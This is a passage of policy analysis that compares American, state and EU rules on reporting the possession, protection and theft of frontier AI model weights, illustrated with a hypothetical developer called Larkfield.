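| Instrument | Who answers | To whom | What it covers on weights | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 (revoked) | Developers of dual-use foundation models | BIS | Owners, possessors and protections | No | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
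| New survey under section 705 | Any company that BIS questions | BIS | Whatever BIS asks, within the limits of the Act | No | The same |
| SB 53 | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | The public | Practices that secure unreleased weights | Yes, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same developers | The public and a state office | Largely the same practices | Framework yes, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
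| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | The AI Office | Expected attackers and protections; an internal register of copies | Summaries only | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | Nothing in the order; the framework is unpublished | No | None |

Information about protections is the easiest part of clause (B) to recover. California already requires large developers to describe their protections publicly, New York will soon do the same, and the European reports go into more detail. BIS can read the California frameworks on the companies' websites without surveying them. The frameworks show which developers are willing to commit to measures such as a limit on the number of people who can copy a model, but not which buildings are least secure.

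Information about who possesses model weights is much harder to recover. No current American law requires a developer to give the government a list of everyone who holds its weights. The European register comes close, but the developer keeps it unless the Commission asks for it, and the measure concerns weights that the developer has not released. None of these systems requires hosts or customers to report that they hold a copy of someone else's model, and neither did Biden's order.

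American rules no longer cover ownership of the weights. Officials might now learn that a foreign partner has a contractual right to Larkfield's next model only if the partner also invested in Larkfield and the foreign investment committee reviewed the deal, or if a future export rule required a license. A licensing contract without an investment, signed with a partner in a friendly country, could avoid both the review and the license requirement.

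Clause (A) also covered the protection of the training process, which the remaining duties address poorly. California's wording on "unauthorized modification" fits an intruder who changes a finished file of weights better than one who plants examples in the training data, because in the second case the developer produces the faulty weights itself. The EU's duty to secure a model throughout its life provides a better basis for asking about tampering with training data.

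The rules differ most after a theft. Suppose Larkfield discovers in February 2027 that someone has copied its newest weights from the server in Dublin. Under the European code, it has five days to inform the AI Office. Under California's definition, it has nothing to report unless someone is injured or killed, and New York's amended law probably leads to the same result. If Larkfield has joined the voluntary framework, the unpublished terms may or may not require it to notify the US government. The European Commission could well learn before any government that a foreign power might have an American company's best model.
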